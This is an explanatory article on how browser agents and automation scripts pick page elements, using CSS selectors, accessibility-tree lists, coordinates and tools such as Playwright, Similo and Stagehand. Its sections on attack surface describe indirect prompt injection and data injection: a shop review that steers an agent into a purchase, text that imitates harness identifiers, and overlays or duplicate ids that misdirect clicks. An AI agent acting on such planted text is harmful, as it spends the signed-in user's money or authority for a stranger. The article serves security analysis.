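# CSS selectors and natural-language element targeting in browser agents: guarantees and attack surface

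## What happens when a program clicks on a web page

In browser automation, a program operates a website in place of a person. It opens pages, presses buttons, fills in forms and reads the results. Software testers have long used it. AI browser agents now automate sites for which nobody wrote a script, using a large language model to decide each step from a request in ordinary language. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these agents, which interpret the user's goal and adapt to the site, with older tools such as Selenium and Puppeteer, which follow a fixed script.

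Before it clicks, either kind of program must identify which item on the page to click. Older automation names the item with a selector, a pattern that the browser matches by fixed rules. Many agents instead use semantic targeting, in which the model reads some view of the page and picks an item that fits a description such as "the button that loads more reviews". Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that what a click does depends on the item under the cursor, so nobody can tell whether a click is harmful from the action type alone.

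### The shop page

For example, a product page in an online shop might have a "Buy Now" button, a few customer reviews, a "Next Page" button that loads more reviews, and an advertisement in a box at the side. One of the reviews was written by a stranger. The user, who is signed in and has a payment card on file, asks an agent only for a summary of the reviews. A correct run reads the reviews, clicking "Next Page" as often as necessary, and reports back without clicking "Buy Now".

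Apart from the advertisement, the example comes from *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to show how a review could cause a purchase.

### Three views of one page

The shop's server sends the page as HTML, a text format that uses tags to mark the page's elements, such as buttons, links, text fields and paragraphs. An element can have attributes, which are named settings such as the address behind a link. The browser turns this text into the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree of elements in memory. On the shop page, one branch of the tree holds the list of reviews, and each review is a smaller branch with its own paragraph of text. According to WHATWG's *Introduction* to the HTML standard, scripts in the page can alter this tree, for example by changing where a link leads. The DOM at the moment of a click may therefore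 differ from what the server first sent.

The browser uses the DOM to build a second description of the page, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive software. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties for each entry: a name, a description, a role and a state. The "Next Page" button becomes an entry with the role "button" and the name "Next Page", and the tree omits most elements that exist only for layout. *Accessibility Trees for AI Browsing* (Etienne, 2026) estimates that the tree is often a fifth to a tenth of the size of the HTML. That is a developer's rule of thumb, but it explains why the tree appeals to anyone who pays for a model by the amount of text it processes.

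The third view is the picture on the screen, which the browser draws from the DOM and the page's styling rules. A screenshot of it contains only pixels, with no roles or names and no reliable mark of where the shop's content ends and the advertisement begins.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, observes that agents have borrowed screenshots, which suit people, the DOM, which suits scripts, and the accessibility tree, which suits assistive technology. None of the three records which party wrote which content, and they do not always agree. The aria-hidden attribute can remove an element from the accessibility tree while it stays on the screen. A hidden form field is absent from the accessibility tree, yet the browser submits it with the rest of the form. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, found two more cases while building a screenshot-based agent. The browser draws the list of a standard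 dropdown outside the page, so the options never appear in the screenshot. Some sites store digits as rare characters that only the site's own font displays as numbers, so a program reading the DOM finds gibberish where a person sees a price.

### The loop, and who does what in it

An agent repeatedly observes the page, chooses an action and applies it to the live page, until the task is complete or stuck. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle in much the same terms as most of the field.

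The model only reads and writes. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, does everything else: it prepares the model's view of the page and carries out its actions. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the company's model, Claude, has no direct connection to the computer, and the developer's own application receives each request, performs it and returns the result. In the shop, the harness captures a view of the page and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model replies with a request to click "Next Page". The harness finds that button and clicks it, the shop loads more reviews, and the harness captures the page again.

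Grounding is the step of matching an intended action to a particular element or screen position. With a text view, the harness usually gives each element a short identifier, and the model names the identifier of the element to act on. For example, the documentation of Playwright, a widely used automation tool, shows a "Submit" button with the reference e12, which the model repeats to click it. With a screenshot, the model gives coordinates. Some products, including Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, offer both methods.

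Even without an attack, the harness may act on a different element from the one the model believes it is acting on. We call this mismatch the perception gap. In Han's agent, the service that ran the model shrank each screenshot from 1920×1080 pixels to about 1440×810 before the model received it, but the harness treated the model's coordinates as positions on the full-size screen. Every click therefore landed at three-quarters of the intended coordinates, and none of the 1,312 clicks fell in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen. After Han corrected the conversion, clicks landed within 1 to 5 pixels of three targets that the agent had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels.

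Such a fault makes the agent click on empty space and try again, which looks like poor reasoning from the outside. In four entries to a competition on live websites, the same model's score rose from 31.0 to 57.0 out of 100 while only the harness changed. Han concedes that some of that rise may be ordinary variation between runs on live sites, but its size suggests that a good part of what users attribute to the model happens after the model has chosen an action.

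A model may take several seconds to answer, and the page can change in that time. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load late and cover the spot the agent has already decided to click.

### Who can write to the page

All the faults so far have been accidents. What somebody could do on purpose depends partly on who supplies each part of the shop page and how much each supplier controls. The table below ranks the suppliers' powers from weakest to strongest.

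| Power | Who holds it in the shop | What the holder can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A reviewer | The words of a review |
| Image | A reviewer who adds a photo; an advertiser with a banner | Anything drawn inside the picture, including words |
| Markup and code in a separate frame | An advertiser whose advertisement loads as a small page of its own | Everything inside the frame, including buttons, at any time |
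| Code in the page itself | A supplier whose script the shop has included | Any element on the page |
| The whole site | The shop | The page, its scripts and the server's answers |

A shop must escape reviews to ensure that reviewers can add only text to its pages. WHATWG tells site owners to escape whatever users type, which means converting the characters that would begin a tag so that the browser displays them as text. If the shop forgets, a review can contain a working script that runs for everyone who opens the page. This is called cross-site scripting, and in WHATWG's example, such a script makes purchases in a shop without the customer's knowledge. Escaping reliably prevents this because the browser follows a fixed grammar. It does not stop a plain sentence from persuading a language model, since the sentence contains no markup to convert.

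According to Shapira and colleagues, planted text works on every type of agent, while words inside an image work only on agents that look at screenshots.

The advertiser's frame can hold its own buttons and scripts, but the browser's same-origin policy stops code from one web origin (roughly, one site address) from reading or operating content that belongs to another. The advertisement's scripts therefore cannot press the shop's "Buy Now" button. However, once the harness converts the page into a single text or picture, the advertisement's words appear next to the shop's, and Iqbal argues that the model then cannot reliably tell them apart.

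A script that the shop includes directly faces no such barrier. Musch, Steffens and colleagues note that it runs in the same context and with the same privileges as the shop's own code. A malicious script could click "Buy Now" without any agent, so Iqbal sets that case aside and studies attackers who need the agent to reach their goal. A benign script that inserts someone else's words, such as a promotional note, into the middle of the page is more relevant here. The note's author can supply only text, but the browser treats that text as the shop's own content.

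Most defences assume that the shop itself is trustworthy. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) explains that any guarantee requires trusting some party, and that a malicious site can do harm as soon as it loads. The timing attacks of Jiang and colleagues instead assume an adversary who runs the entire site the agent visits. Success rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable, because the attackers have different levels of control over the site.

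People also easily underestimate how much of a page outsiders can affect. Seip and colleagues count a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. By that test, the shop's average star rating is user-generated, even though no customer typed it. The definition includes many regions too small to carry an attack, but Seip and colleagues accept this because two people can apply the test and get the same answer.

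### Text as an order, text as a fact

Indirect prompt injection means placing content where an agent will read it so that the agent does something its user did not intend. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it the primary new threat to all browsers with built-in agents and lists user reviews as one possible source. It already occurs outside laboratories. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections. That is roughly one for every 78,000 addresses, so a page picked at random is very probably clean, but attackers choose where to place their injections.

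David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they handle the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence from which they predict the next piece of text. A model has no internal boundary between commands and data like the one a database can enforce. His example is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden words telling a screening system to approve it. Anthropic trains Claude to resist such text and runs classifiers to detect it, but still warns developers that instructions on web pages may override the user's.

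The CV is an example of instruction injection, in which the model treats planted text as an instruction and does the attacker's task instead of the user's. In the shop example, the stranger's review would tell the agent to abandon the summary and buy the product.

In data injection, the model keeps working on the user's task but mistakes planted text for trusted data, meaning facts that the harness or the service supplies, such as an email's sender address or a button's identifier. Choi and colleagues describe an email whose body imitates the layout of a second email, apparently from a coworker. The mail program stores one message, but the model interprets it as two and treats the second sender as genuine. In the shop, a review could imitate the harness's entry for a button, and the agent would click the wrong element while still working on the summary.

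Choi and colleagues distinguish instruction injection from data injection by writing the model's output as *f*(*I*, *T*, *U*), where *I* is the instructions, *T* is trusted data and *U* is untrusted data. The attacker can add text *A* only to *U*. Instruction injection succeeds when *f*(*I*, *T*, *U*+*A*) is almost the same as *f*(*I*+*A*, *T*, *U*), and data injection succeeds when it is almost the same as *f*(*I*, *T*+*A*, *U*). A defence that guards *I* can therefore miss data injection entirely, and many do. Against the agent defences they tested, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and data injection in up to 50%.

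Shapira and colleagues had their best results with instructions that posed as help with the user's own task, such as a notice that a newer version of the site would give a more complete analysis. Such instructions still come from someone other than the user, but a check for whether the agent has strayed from its task may not flag them.

### The confused deputy

When such an attack succeeds, the failure is one that computer security has long called the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write in a system directory to keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission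 to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

The user had no permission to access that file. The compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf with no way to tell whose permission it was using. Hardy's remedy was to change how files are named rather than add checks to the compiler. The user would pass the compiler a capability, which is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users could pass only the permissions they already had.

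The agent in the shop is a deputy of this kind, because it acts with the user's signed-in account and payment card. The reviewer has neither, and a paragraph of text cannot place an order in an ordinary browser because, as Iqbal explains, the browser determines what an element can do by its type and origin, whatever its wording. The wording matters only once something reads it and acts on it. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable", a flaw he expects developers to contain but never fully remove.

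In Hardy's story, the trouble began when one party supplied a name and another party's authority was used to act on it. The equivalent step for a click is picking the element, so it matters what a targeting method guarantees about that element and who can interfere with the guarantee. A selector guarantees an element that matches a stated pattern, whatever the element's text means, and anyone who can alter the page's tags, attributes or positions that the pattern refers to may be able to change which element it returns. Semantic targeting guarantees an element that a model judges to fit a description, and that judgment draws on everything the harness gives the model, including the stranger's review.

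## Targeting an element with a selector

A script can load more reviews on the shop page without any model. Its author looks at the page once, finds the "Next Page" button and writes a selector for it. From then on the browser does the finding. A simplified version of the page's HTML might look like this:

```html
<main>
  <button id="buy">Buy Now</button>
  <ul id="reviews">
    <li><p>Boils fast.</p></li>
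    <li><p>The lid sticks.</p></li>
  </ul>
  <div id="pager">
    <button>Previous Page</button>
    <button id="next" data-action="more-reviews">Next Page</button>
  </div>
  <iframe title="Advertisement"></iframe>
</main>
```

### How the browser matches a selector

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standard for selectors. W3C's *Selectors Level 4*, the current draft, defines a selector as a yes-or-no test on a single element. The browser applies the test to the elements in the DOM and collects those that pass. Several selectors would find the "Next Page" button:

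- `#next` is an id selector. An element passes if its id is "next".
- `button[data-action="more-reviews"]` is an attribute selector. An element passes if its tag is `button` and its `data-action` attribute has exactly the value "more-reviews". Looser forms accept any value that begins with, ends with or contains the given characters.
- `#pager > button:nth-child(2)` is a positional selector. An element passes if it is a button, its parent has the id "pager", and exactly one other element comes before it under that parent.

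*Selectors Level 3* (W3C, 2018) numbers positions from 1 and does not count text between elements. "Next Page" is therefore second in its group, however much text surrounds it.

For a given DOM, a selector built from tags, attributes and positions always returns the same set of elements. A few other selectors, such as `:hover`, also depend on what the user is doing at that moment.

A selector matches elements without interpreting the meaning of the page's text. The standard once had a `:contains()` test for text, but W3C removed it. Among the remaining tests, `:empty` checks whether an element has any content, but not what the content is. Some tools have added text matching back. Playwright's *Other locators*, for example, lists `:has-text()` among the tool's additions to CSS, the web styling language that these selectors come from. Even then, the software only compares characters. A review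 that tells its reader to press "Buy Now" can match if it contains the characters being searched for, but the instruction has no effect.

This guarantee is narrow. The selector may match several elements, the matched element may no longer be the control the selector's author intended, and the click may land on a different element.

### Uniqueness and the checks before a click

An id selector can match more than one element. No two elements in a valid document may share an id, but browsers also display invalid documents, and if two elements have the id "next", `#next` matches both. Under WHATWG's DOM standard, a script that calls `querySelectorAll` gets every match, while one that calls `querySelector` gets only the first in tree order, which is roughly the order in which the elements appear in the HTML.

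Automation tools differ in how they handle a selector that matches several elements. Selenium uses WebDriver, a W3C standard for controlling browsers from another program. WebDriver's Find Element command finds all the matches but returns only the first, without warning that there were others. It reports a "no such element" error only if nothing matches. On the shop page, the selector `button` matches three elements, and the command returns the first, "Buy Now".

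In Playwright, the same selector would stop the script. Playwright finds elements through locators, which can hold a selector or a description such as a role and a label. According to Playwright's *Locators*, locators are strict, so an action intended for one element fails with an error if several match. A script can bypass this check by selecting the first, last or *n*th match. Playwright advises against this because the script may click an unintended element after the page changes.

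Once Playwright has a single match, it tests the element's condition before clicking. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* defines four tests:

- **Visible:** the element occupies some area on the page and its style does not hide it. An element with an opacity of zero passes, although nobody can see it.
- **Stable:** the element has kept the same position and size for at least two consecutive animation frames.
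- **Enabled:** the element is not a form control that the page has switched off.
- **Receives events:** no other element would capture a click at the chosen point.

Playwright repeats the tests until the element passes them all. If the time limit expires first, the script gets an error. The tests vary by action. Before filling in a text field, Playwright checks that the field is visible, enabled and editable, but not whether something covers it. Before sending a single key press, it checks none of these things. A script can also use the `force` option to skip tests, including the one for whether something covers the element.

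WebDriver's click command scrolls the element into view and returns an error if the element stays out of view or if something covers its centre. Unlike Playwright, it does not wait for the element to stop moving. It acts on the same element it found earlier, and returns a "stale element reference" error if that element has left the page. Playwright runs the locator again for every action and uses whatever matches now. This suits pages that constantly rebuild their buttons, but a replacement is not detected if it matches the same locator.

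### A telephone link that became "Support"

All of these checks can pass on the wrong element. Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, give an example from the home page of Zoom.us. In September 2022 the bar at the top of the page contained a link that started a call to Zoom's telephone number. This selector found it:

`#black-topbar > div > ul > li:nth-child(2) > a`

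The selector describes a route through the tree from the element with the id "black-topbar", down through a `div` and a list, to the link inside the list's second item. By January 2023 Zoom had redesigned the page, and the same route led to the "Support" button. The browser still followed the selector exactly. A test script using it would have clicked "Support" and continued without an error, perhaps failing several steps later on the wrong page. Kluge and Stocco note that such faults are particularly hard to repair, because the developer must trace the failure back to the point where the script first went wrong.

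Playwright's tests are not designed to catch this. They check whether an element is ready for a click, so a working "Support" button passes them. To catch the error, the script would have to compare the element with a recorded detail of the original, such as the telephone number in its text.

Selectors also often break in the ordinary way, by failing visibly. XPath is another pattern language for finding elements, and people often use it to write routes through the tree. Kluge and Stocco report that 26% of XPath locators break. They also cite an industrial study of four test suites in which repairs after a release took 0.60 hours with id locators and 3.05 hours with XPath locators. Playwright's documentation recommends neither CSS nor XPath selectors, and presents long positional chains much like Zoom's as bad practice.

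### Role, label and text locators

Playwright recommends locators based on what a user perceives. A script can select the element with the role "button" and the name "Next Page", the field with the label "Password", or an element containing certain text. On Zoom's page, a locator for a link with the telephone number as its name would have either found that link in its new place or failed with an error, instead of returning "Support".

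Like CSS selectors, these locators involve no model and give the same result for the same page. However, the result depends on words, and the default matching rules are loose. According to Playwright's *Locator*, the reference page for these commands, a role locator ignores capitalisation and accepts any name that contains the requested string. A request for a button named "next" would match both "Next Page" and "Next-day delivery". The `exact` option requires the whole name with the same capitals.

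The name can also differ from the text on the screen. It comes from the accessibility tree, and a site can set it with the `aria-label` attribute. A button that displays "Buy Now" can have the name "Next Page", and a role locator will match it by that name. Role locators also skip visible elements that the page has removed from the accessibility tree.

Wording also changes for ordinary reasons. If the shop renames its button "More reviews" or shows the page in French, the locator stops working. Kluge and Stocco give a success rate of around 82% for locators that combine a tag with text. Playwright's documentation describes test ids as the most resilient choice. These are attributes that developers add for automation and leave alone when the wording changes. They suit a company testing its own site, but a program visiting other people's sites can use them only where the developers have added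 them.

### Choosing the most similar element

One way to repair a broken locator automatically is to try a list of fallbacks. *Beyond LLM-Based Test Automation* (Joseph, 2026) describes a tool that tries ten kinds of locator in order, from role and name down to visible text, and keeps the first that matches. If none matches, the tool marks the step as failed. On a demonstration shop, it found 14 of 17 target elements, and the other three required a login or a completed order.

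Similo, an algorithm that Nass and colleagues published in 2023, instead ranks every element on the page. While the original locator still works, Similo records 14 properties of the target, including its tag, text, size, location and the text around it. After the locator breaks, it compares the target *T* with each candidate *C* on the new page:

Similo(*T*, *C*) = Σ *cᵢ* × similarity(*T.aᵢ*, *C.aᵢ*)

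Here *aᵢ* is one property, the similarity lies between 0 (different) and 1 (identical), and *cᵢ* is the property's weight. Tag, name, id, visible text and neighbouring text each have a weight of 1.5, and the other nine properties each have a weight of 0.5. The candidate with the highest total is selected.

Suppose the shop has changed its "Next Page" link into a button, and a link labelled "Last Page" now occupies the old position. The table shows both candidates' scores on five of the properties. The values for neighbouring text and location are invented for the example, and the others follow from the rules.

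| Property | Weight | "Next Page" button: similarity | Points | "Last Page" link: similarity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Visible text | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Neighbouring text | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Is it a button? | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Location | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **2.8** | | **4.4** |

Similo picks "Last Page". Its text similarity counts how many characters must change, and turning "Next Page" into "Last Page" takes only three changes in nine characters, although the two buttons do different things. If the shop had kept "Next Page" as a link, that link would have scored 4.8 and won narrowly.

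Kluge and Stocco found the same fault on the Zoom page. The "Join" link had become a button, and Similo selected "Sign Up Free", which was still a link and had a similar shape and position.

The more fundamental problem is that some candidate always has the highest score, even when the right element is gone. If the shop removed "Next Page", an id selector would find nothing and the script would stop with an error. Similo would return the best remaining match, and the script could click the wrong element without anyone noticing.

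A minimum score gives only limited protection against choosing the wrong element. The software library that Kluge and Stocco built can warn about low scores, but in the example above the wrong element scores higher than the right one, so any minimum that excluded it would also exclude the right one. VON Similo, a later variant, was reported to classify about 94% of element pairs correctly with a fixed threshold, but Kluge and Stocco point out that a page has around 800 elements to compare with the target. If the threshold rejects 97% of the non-matching elements, about 24 still pass.

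VON Similo scores groups of overlapping elements, such as a button together with its icon and text, and takes the best similarity within the group for each property. Every member of the group gets the same score, so the choice among them is arbitrary. This rarely matters for clicks, since pressing any part of a button presses the button, but to type, the program needs the text field itself. Kluge and Stocco introduced HybridSimilo, which uses VON Similo to shortlist ten candidates and Similo to choose among them. LLM VON Similo, another variant, uses a language model for the final choice.

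To compare the methods, Kluge and Stocco spent three months tracking elements by hand across 16 versions of 30 popular home pages, taken four months apart. This produced 10,376 pairs of old and new elements. The usual unique locators (id and XPath) had stopped working in 2,012 of them. HybridSimilo found the exact element in 1,988 of those cases (98.8%) and returned a different element in the other 24.

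Kluge and Stocco concede that figure may be too optimistic for other sites because they tuned the weights on the same benchmark, though they used cross-validation to limit the effect. The original Similo, whose weights predate the benchmark, reached 95.8%, and a version of HybridSimilo tuned on older data reached 96.4%, so about 96% seems a fairer expectation for similar pages. The interval between page versions matters even more. On older test sets with gaps of one to five years, the configuration that scored 98.8% found only 81–85% of elements with broken locators. Home pages also consist mostly of links, images and menus, so results might differ on a checkout form.

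### What each party on the page can do

The examples so far have assumed that nobody is trying to mislead the program. Attacks on a selector follow from the matching rules, so their results are easier to predict than those of attacks on a model. The table shows what happens to a script that targets "Next Page" when somebody changes the shop page.

| Change to the page | Selector in use | Playwright, default settings | WebDriver |
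|---|---|---|---|
| A review contains misleading words | Any of the three above | Correct click | Correct click |
| Something covers the button | Any of the three above | Error | Error |
| Another element has the id "next" and comes earlier | `#next` | Error | Wrong click |
| Another element has the id "next" and comes later | `#next` | Error | Correct click |
| An extra element comes first inside `#pager` | `#pager > button:nth-child(2)` | Wrong click | Wrong click |
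| The id moves from the real button to another one | `#next` | Wrong click | Wrong click |

If the shop escapes review text, a reviewer cannot add tags or attributes, and so cannot change what the selectors for "Next Page" match. A small exception is selectors that pick a review by its position. The shop puts each new review in its own list item, so if the newest comes first, posting one changes which review is second.

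Text locators give the reviewer more influence. A search for any element containing "Next Page" also matches a review that mentions the button. Playwright then reports two matches and stops. If the script is written to take the first match, it clicks the review, which comes earlier in the tree, and continues as though more reviews had loaded. A role locator doesn't match the review, because a paragraph is not a button, but it can still match the wrong element if the shop puts reviewers' words into its controls. For example, if each review has a "Follow" button that includes the reviewer's username, a reviewer named "Next Page" would produce a button named "Follow Next Page", which the default substring rule would match. The `exact` option prevents this by requiring the full name to match.

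Similo also includes neighbouring text in its scores, so words in a review close to a button can shift them a little. Kluge and Stocco tested ordinary redesigns, in which nobody was trying to imitate the target, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well Similo would work if someone were.

An advertiser in a separate frame can write any markup there, including a button with the id "next". This doesn't affect a search of the main page, because the frame's contents form a separate tree and Playwright searches inside a frame only when the script specifies that frame. The advertiser may be able to cover the real button if the shop allows the advertisement to expand or float over the page. Playwright then waits until its time limit and reports an error, while WebDriver reports that another element intercepted the click. Selenium's *Class ElementClickInterceptedException* documents the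 same error. The advertiser can therefore stop the script but gains nothing by doing so.

A developer tired of pop-ups may respond to the error by adding the `force` option. Playwright will then click at the chosen point without checking what is on top, so the advertisement receives the click. Playwright's `dispatchEvent` avoids this by sending the click event straight to the element, but it skips every other check as well.

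Someone who can insert markup into the page has more options. This could be a reviewer on a site that allows formatted HTML, or the supplier of a widget that the shop includes. If they place an element with the real button's id among the reviews, it comes before the button in the page, so WebDriver returns the duplicate. Playwright stops instead, as it does when someone adds a second button with the same role and name.

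Strictness does not protect positional selectors. An extra element at the start of the pager makes "Previous Page" the second item, and neither tool reports an error because the selector still matches only one element. An outsider must be able to insert the element into the pager itself, since adding elements inside a review does not change the pager's count. A long path such as Zoom's depends on a count or a parent at every level, so it can be disturbed in more places than a short selector anchored to a part of the page that outsiders cannot edit.

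Strictness also fails when an attacker replaces the real button instead of adding a second match. If the attacker can hide "Next Page" from the accessibility tree and add an imitation, the role locator matches only the imitation. Similarly, moving the id to another button makes `#next` match the wrong one. These attacks usually require a script or control over the page's styling. No selector protects against an attacker with that much control, but a strict one turns many weaker attacks into errors.

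## Targeting an element by description

In semantic targeting, a language model matches the user's request to an element on the page, so the agent can find the element without a hand-written selector. For example, a user on the shop page might type "show more reviews". No element has that name, but the model can connect the request with the "Next Page" button. Ordinary code handles the steps before and after this match.

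### From the page to a list

The harness asks the browser for a description of the page and reduces it to text. For the shop page, the result might look like this:

```
main [ref_1]
  button "Buy Now" [ref_2]
  list [ref_3]
    listitem [ref_4]: Boils fast.
    listitem [ref_5]: The lid sticks.
  button "Previous Page" [ref_6]
  button "Next Page" [ref_7]
  iframe "Advertisement" [ref_8]
```

Each line gives an element's role, its name or text if it has any, and an identifier. The list can be much shorter than the HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in a similar list.

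The accessibility tree omits some useful information. In the HTML, the "Next Page" button has a `data-action` attribute with the value "more-reviews", which describes what the button does more plainly than anything else on the page. The tree leaves this attribute out, so the model has to infer the button's purpose from its name and its place after the reviews. The tree also omits the `div` that grouped the two paging buttons.

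Size limits also remove elements from the list. In the browser tool that Anthropic specifies for Claude, the standard list covers only what is visible in the window, to a depth of 15 levels, and the developer should cut it off at 50,000 characters. If the reviews are long, "Next Page" may be below the edge of the window and missing from the list until the agent scrolls or requests a fuller one. Filtering for interactive elements also shortens the list, dropping the reviews but keeping the buttons.

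While it writes the list, the harness also builds a map that the model never sees:

```
ref_2 → /html[1]/body[1]/main[1]/button[1]
ref_6 → /html[1]/body[1]/main[1]/div[1]/button[1]
ref_7 → /html[1]/body[1]/main[1]/div[1]/button[2]
```

This map stores an XPath for each element. Anthropic lets the developer store either a selector or the browser's internal number for the element, and the choice matters if the page changes while the model is working. An internal number belongs to one particular element, so the lookup fails if that element is gone. An XPath, like any positional selector, can lead to the wrong element instead. For example, if the shop's script inserts a button at the front of the pager, `ref_7` leads to "Previous Page".

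### From the list to a click

The model receives the user's request, the list, and the session record, which may include text from earlier pages. It replies with a short structured message containing an action (`left_click`) and a target (`ref_7`). The harness parses the message, looks up `ref_7` in its map, clicks that element, and captures the page again.

| Step | What passes to the next step | What stays behind |
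|---|---|---|
| The browser builds the accessibility tree | Roles, names, states and text | Ids, `data-action`, most grouping elements, colours |
| The harness writes the list | Text with identifiers | Elements outside the window or past a size limit |
| The model chooses | `left_click`, `ref_7` | The user's request, the rejected candidates, any doubt about the choice |

The code that performs the click therefore receives only an identifier. It cannot detect that `ref_2` would be an unlikely match for "show more reviews" unless the developer adds a separate check.

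Harnesses check whether an identifier is still current. According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, which documents the tool's interface for AI agents, an identifier is valid until the page changes. Using an old one produces an error that suggests capturing a new list. Anthropic's service cannot detect an outdated identifier, so the developer's code has to return the error. Anthropic also tells developers not to renumber a tab's elements until the tab loads another page. If a banner appeared and the harness renumbered everything, the `ref_7` the model had just read would belong to a different element.

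A model can also return several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. A successful click on the wrong element doesn't count as a failure, so the harness goes on to type the query into whatever element has keyboard focus.

### How Stagehand turns a sentence into an element

Stagehand, a library from the cloud-browser company Browserbase, runs this whole chain with a single command. A developer writes `act("click the button that loads more reviews")`, and the library finds the element and clicks it.

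Browserbase's *Taming iframes* explains how an earlier version of Stagehand did this. Stagehand fetched the accessibility tree and the DOM from Chrome, combined them into an indented list with a number for each element, and mapped each number to an XPath. When the model answered with a number, Stagehand looked up the XPath and acted on the element there. The current version, which Browserbase's *Introducing Stagehand v4* (2026) announced in August, removes more of the tree before the model reads it, partly because irrelevant entries take up time and attention.

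Stagehand also merges the contents of every frame into one list. This is convenient when a button is inside a payment provider's frame, for example, but it also lets content in other frames interfere with the search. A "Next Page" button in the advertiser's frame, which a selector search of the main page would ignore, becomes a candidate alongside the shop's. Developers can exclude the advertisement with the `ignoreLocators` option or restrict the search to one part of the page, both of which require a selector.

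The model also needs a way to report that nothing fits. Mintlify's *How Stagehand works* reproduces the version 3 prompt, which requests the matching element if there is one and then contains the instruction "Otherwise, return an empty object." An empty result therefore depends on the model's judgment that no candidate is good enough, whereas a selector's empty result follows from the matching rules.

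The `observe` command performs the same search but stops before the click. Stagehand's *Observe* shows that it returns a list of suggested actions. For the shop page, one of them might be:

```
{
  description: "Next Page button",
  method: "click",
  arguments: [],
  selector: "xpath=/html[1]/body[1]/main[1]/div[1]/button[2]"
}
```

Stagehand's *What is act()?* explains that the developer can inspect this result and pass it to `act`, which then runs it without a model. The result identifies the element by a long positional selector, of the kind that led from Zoom's telephone link to "Support". The risk of clicking the wrong element is small if the click follows within a second, but larger if the developer stores the selector for later use.

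### Lists, numbered marks and coordinates

Agents use three main interfaces to specify which element the harness should click: a text list, a screenshot with numbered marks, and a screenshot with bare coordinates.

By default, Playwright's agent interface gives the model a text list of every element in the accessibility tree, including paragraphs, each with its own identifier. Most commands return a new list after they run. Playwright recommends these identifiers over selectors because each one points to the exact element the model has just read about.

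The list is only as good as the site's accessibility information. Vardanyan found well-known form builders with unlabelled buttons for opening date pickers, and sites that put help text at the end of the page without connecting it to the field it explains. The list may also fail to show that a dialog covers the buttons behind it, so the agent tries to click something a person couldn't reach. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their interface on a canvas, a single element whose contents have no separate entries in the list.

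Numbered marks on a screenshot let the model judge the page's layout while the harness still looks up an exact element. Vercel Labs' command-line tool agent-browser added them in version 0.12.0, according to NewReleases' *github vercel-labs/agent-browser v0.12.0*. Its `--annotate` option numbers each interactive element in the screenshot and prints a legend that links the numbers to the tool's usual identifiers. In the source code published as Docs.rs' *agent-browser 0.19.0*, each mark has a number, an identifier, a role, a box and, where available, a name.

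Marks work well for a handful of controls, but Vardanyan found that the labels on a date picker with cells 24 pixels wide overlapped so much that the model could not read the screenshot. Marks don't solve the canvas problem either, because the harness can only number elements it has found in the page's structure.

With bare coordinates, the model looks at a screenshot and replies with a position. In Anthropic's computer use tool, for example, the model might request a left click at `[512, 742]`, measured in pixels from the screenshot's top left corner. Google's *Computer use* describes the same kind of reply from its own model. Coordinates can reach anything on the screen, including a canvas, and Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends them for maps, image editors and custom controls without accessibility labels.

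However, the reply gives a position rather than identifying an element. The browser sends the click to whatever is on top at that position when the click arrives. If an advertisement loaded late and took the button's place, as on the Forbes homepage, it would receive the click and the harness would report success. With an identifier, the harness would normally have found the button in its new place or returned an error.

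### Why developers let a model choose

Selectors tie a script to one version of a site. Human testers work from instructions such as "Click 'Login' button", which don't mention the page's structure and so don't need to change when it does. Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* that an agent can follow much the same instructions.

A model will probably still recognise the shop's button after a change of wording or language that would break a role locator. Similo confused "Next Page" with "Last Page", which a model is unlikely to do. An agent can also work on a site that nobody has written a script for, which matters most for a general assistant whose user may ask for any site.

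Stagehand presents its library as a compromise between scripts that break with every redesign and agents that behave unpredictably. This is a vendor's description, but the trade-off is real. Chevrot and colleagues suggest only that agents may be naturally more resilient to small changes. Their benchmark measures how well agents carry out written tests, not how often they keep working after a redesign.

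### Errors without an attacker

Agents make mistakes even on pages that contain no attack. In April 2025, Chevrot and colleagues tested agents on 113 test cases that four professional testers had written for three web applications. Each agent had to follow the steps and decide whether the application had passed. Their better agent, PinATA, reached the correct verdict in about 60% of cases. One recurring error was misinterpreting the actions or the expected results.

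In November 2025, Vardanyan reported that an agent combining a text list with occasional screenshots completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a set of browser tasks. People completed 95.7%, and earlier agents about 50%. Vardanyan founded the company that makes the agent. Both results are old for this field, and current models probably do better.

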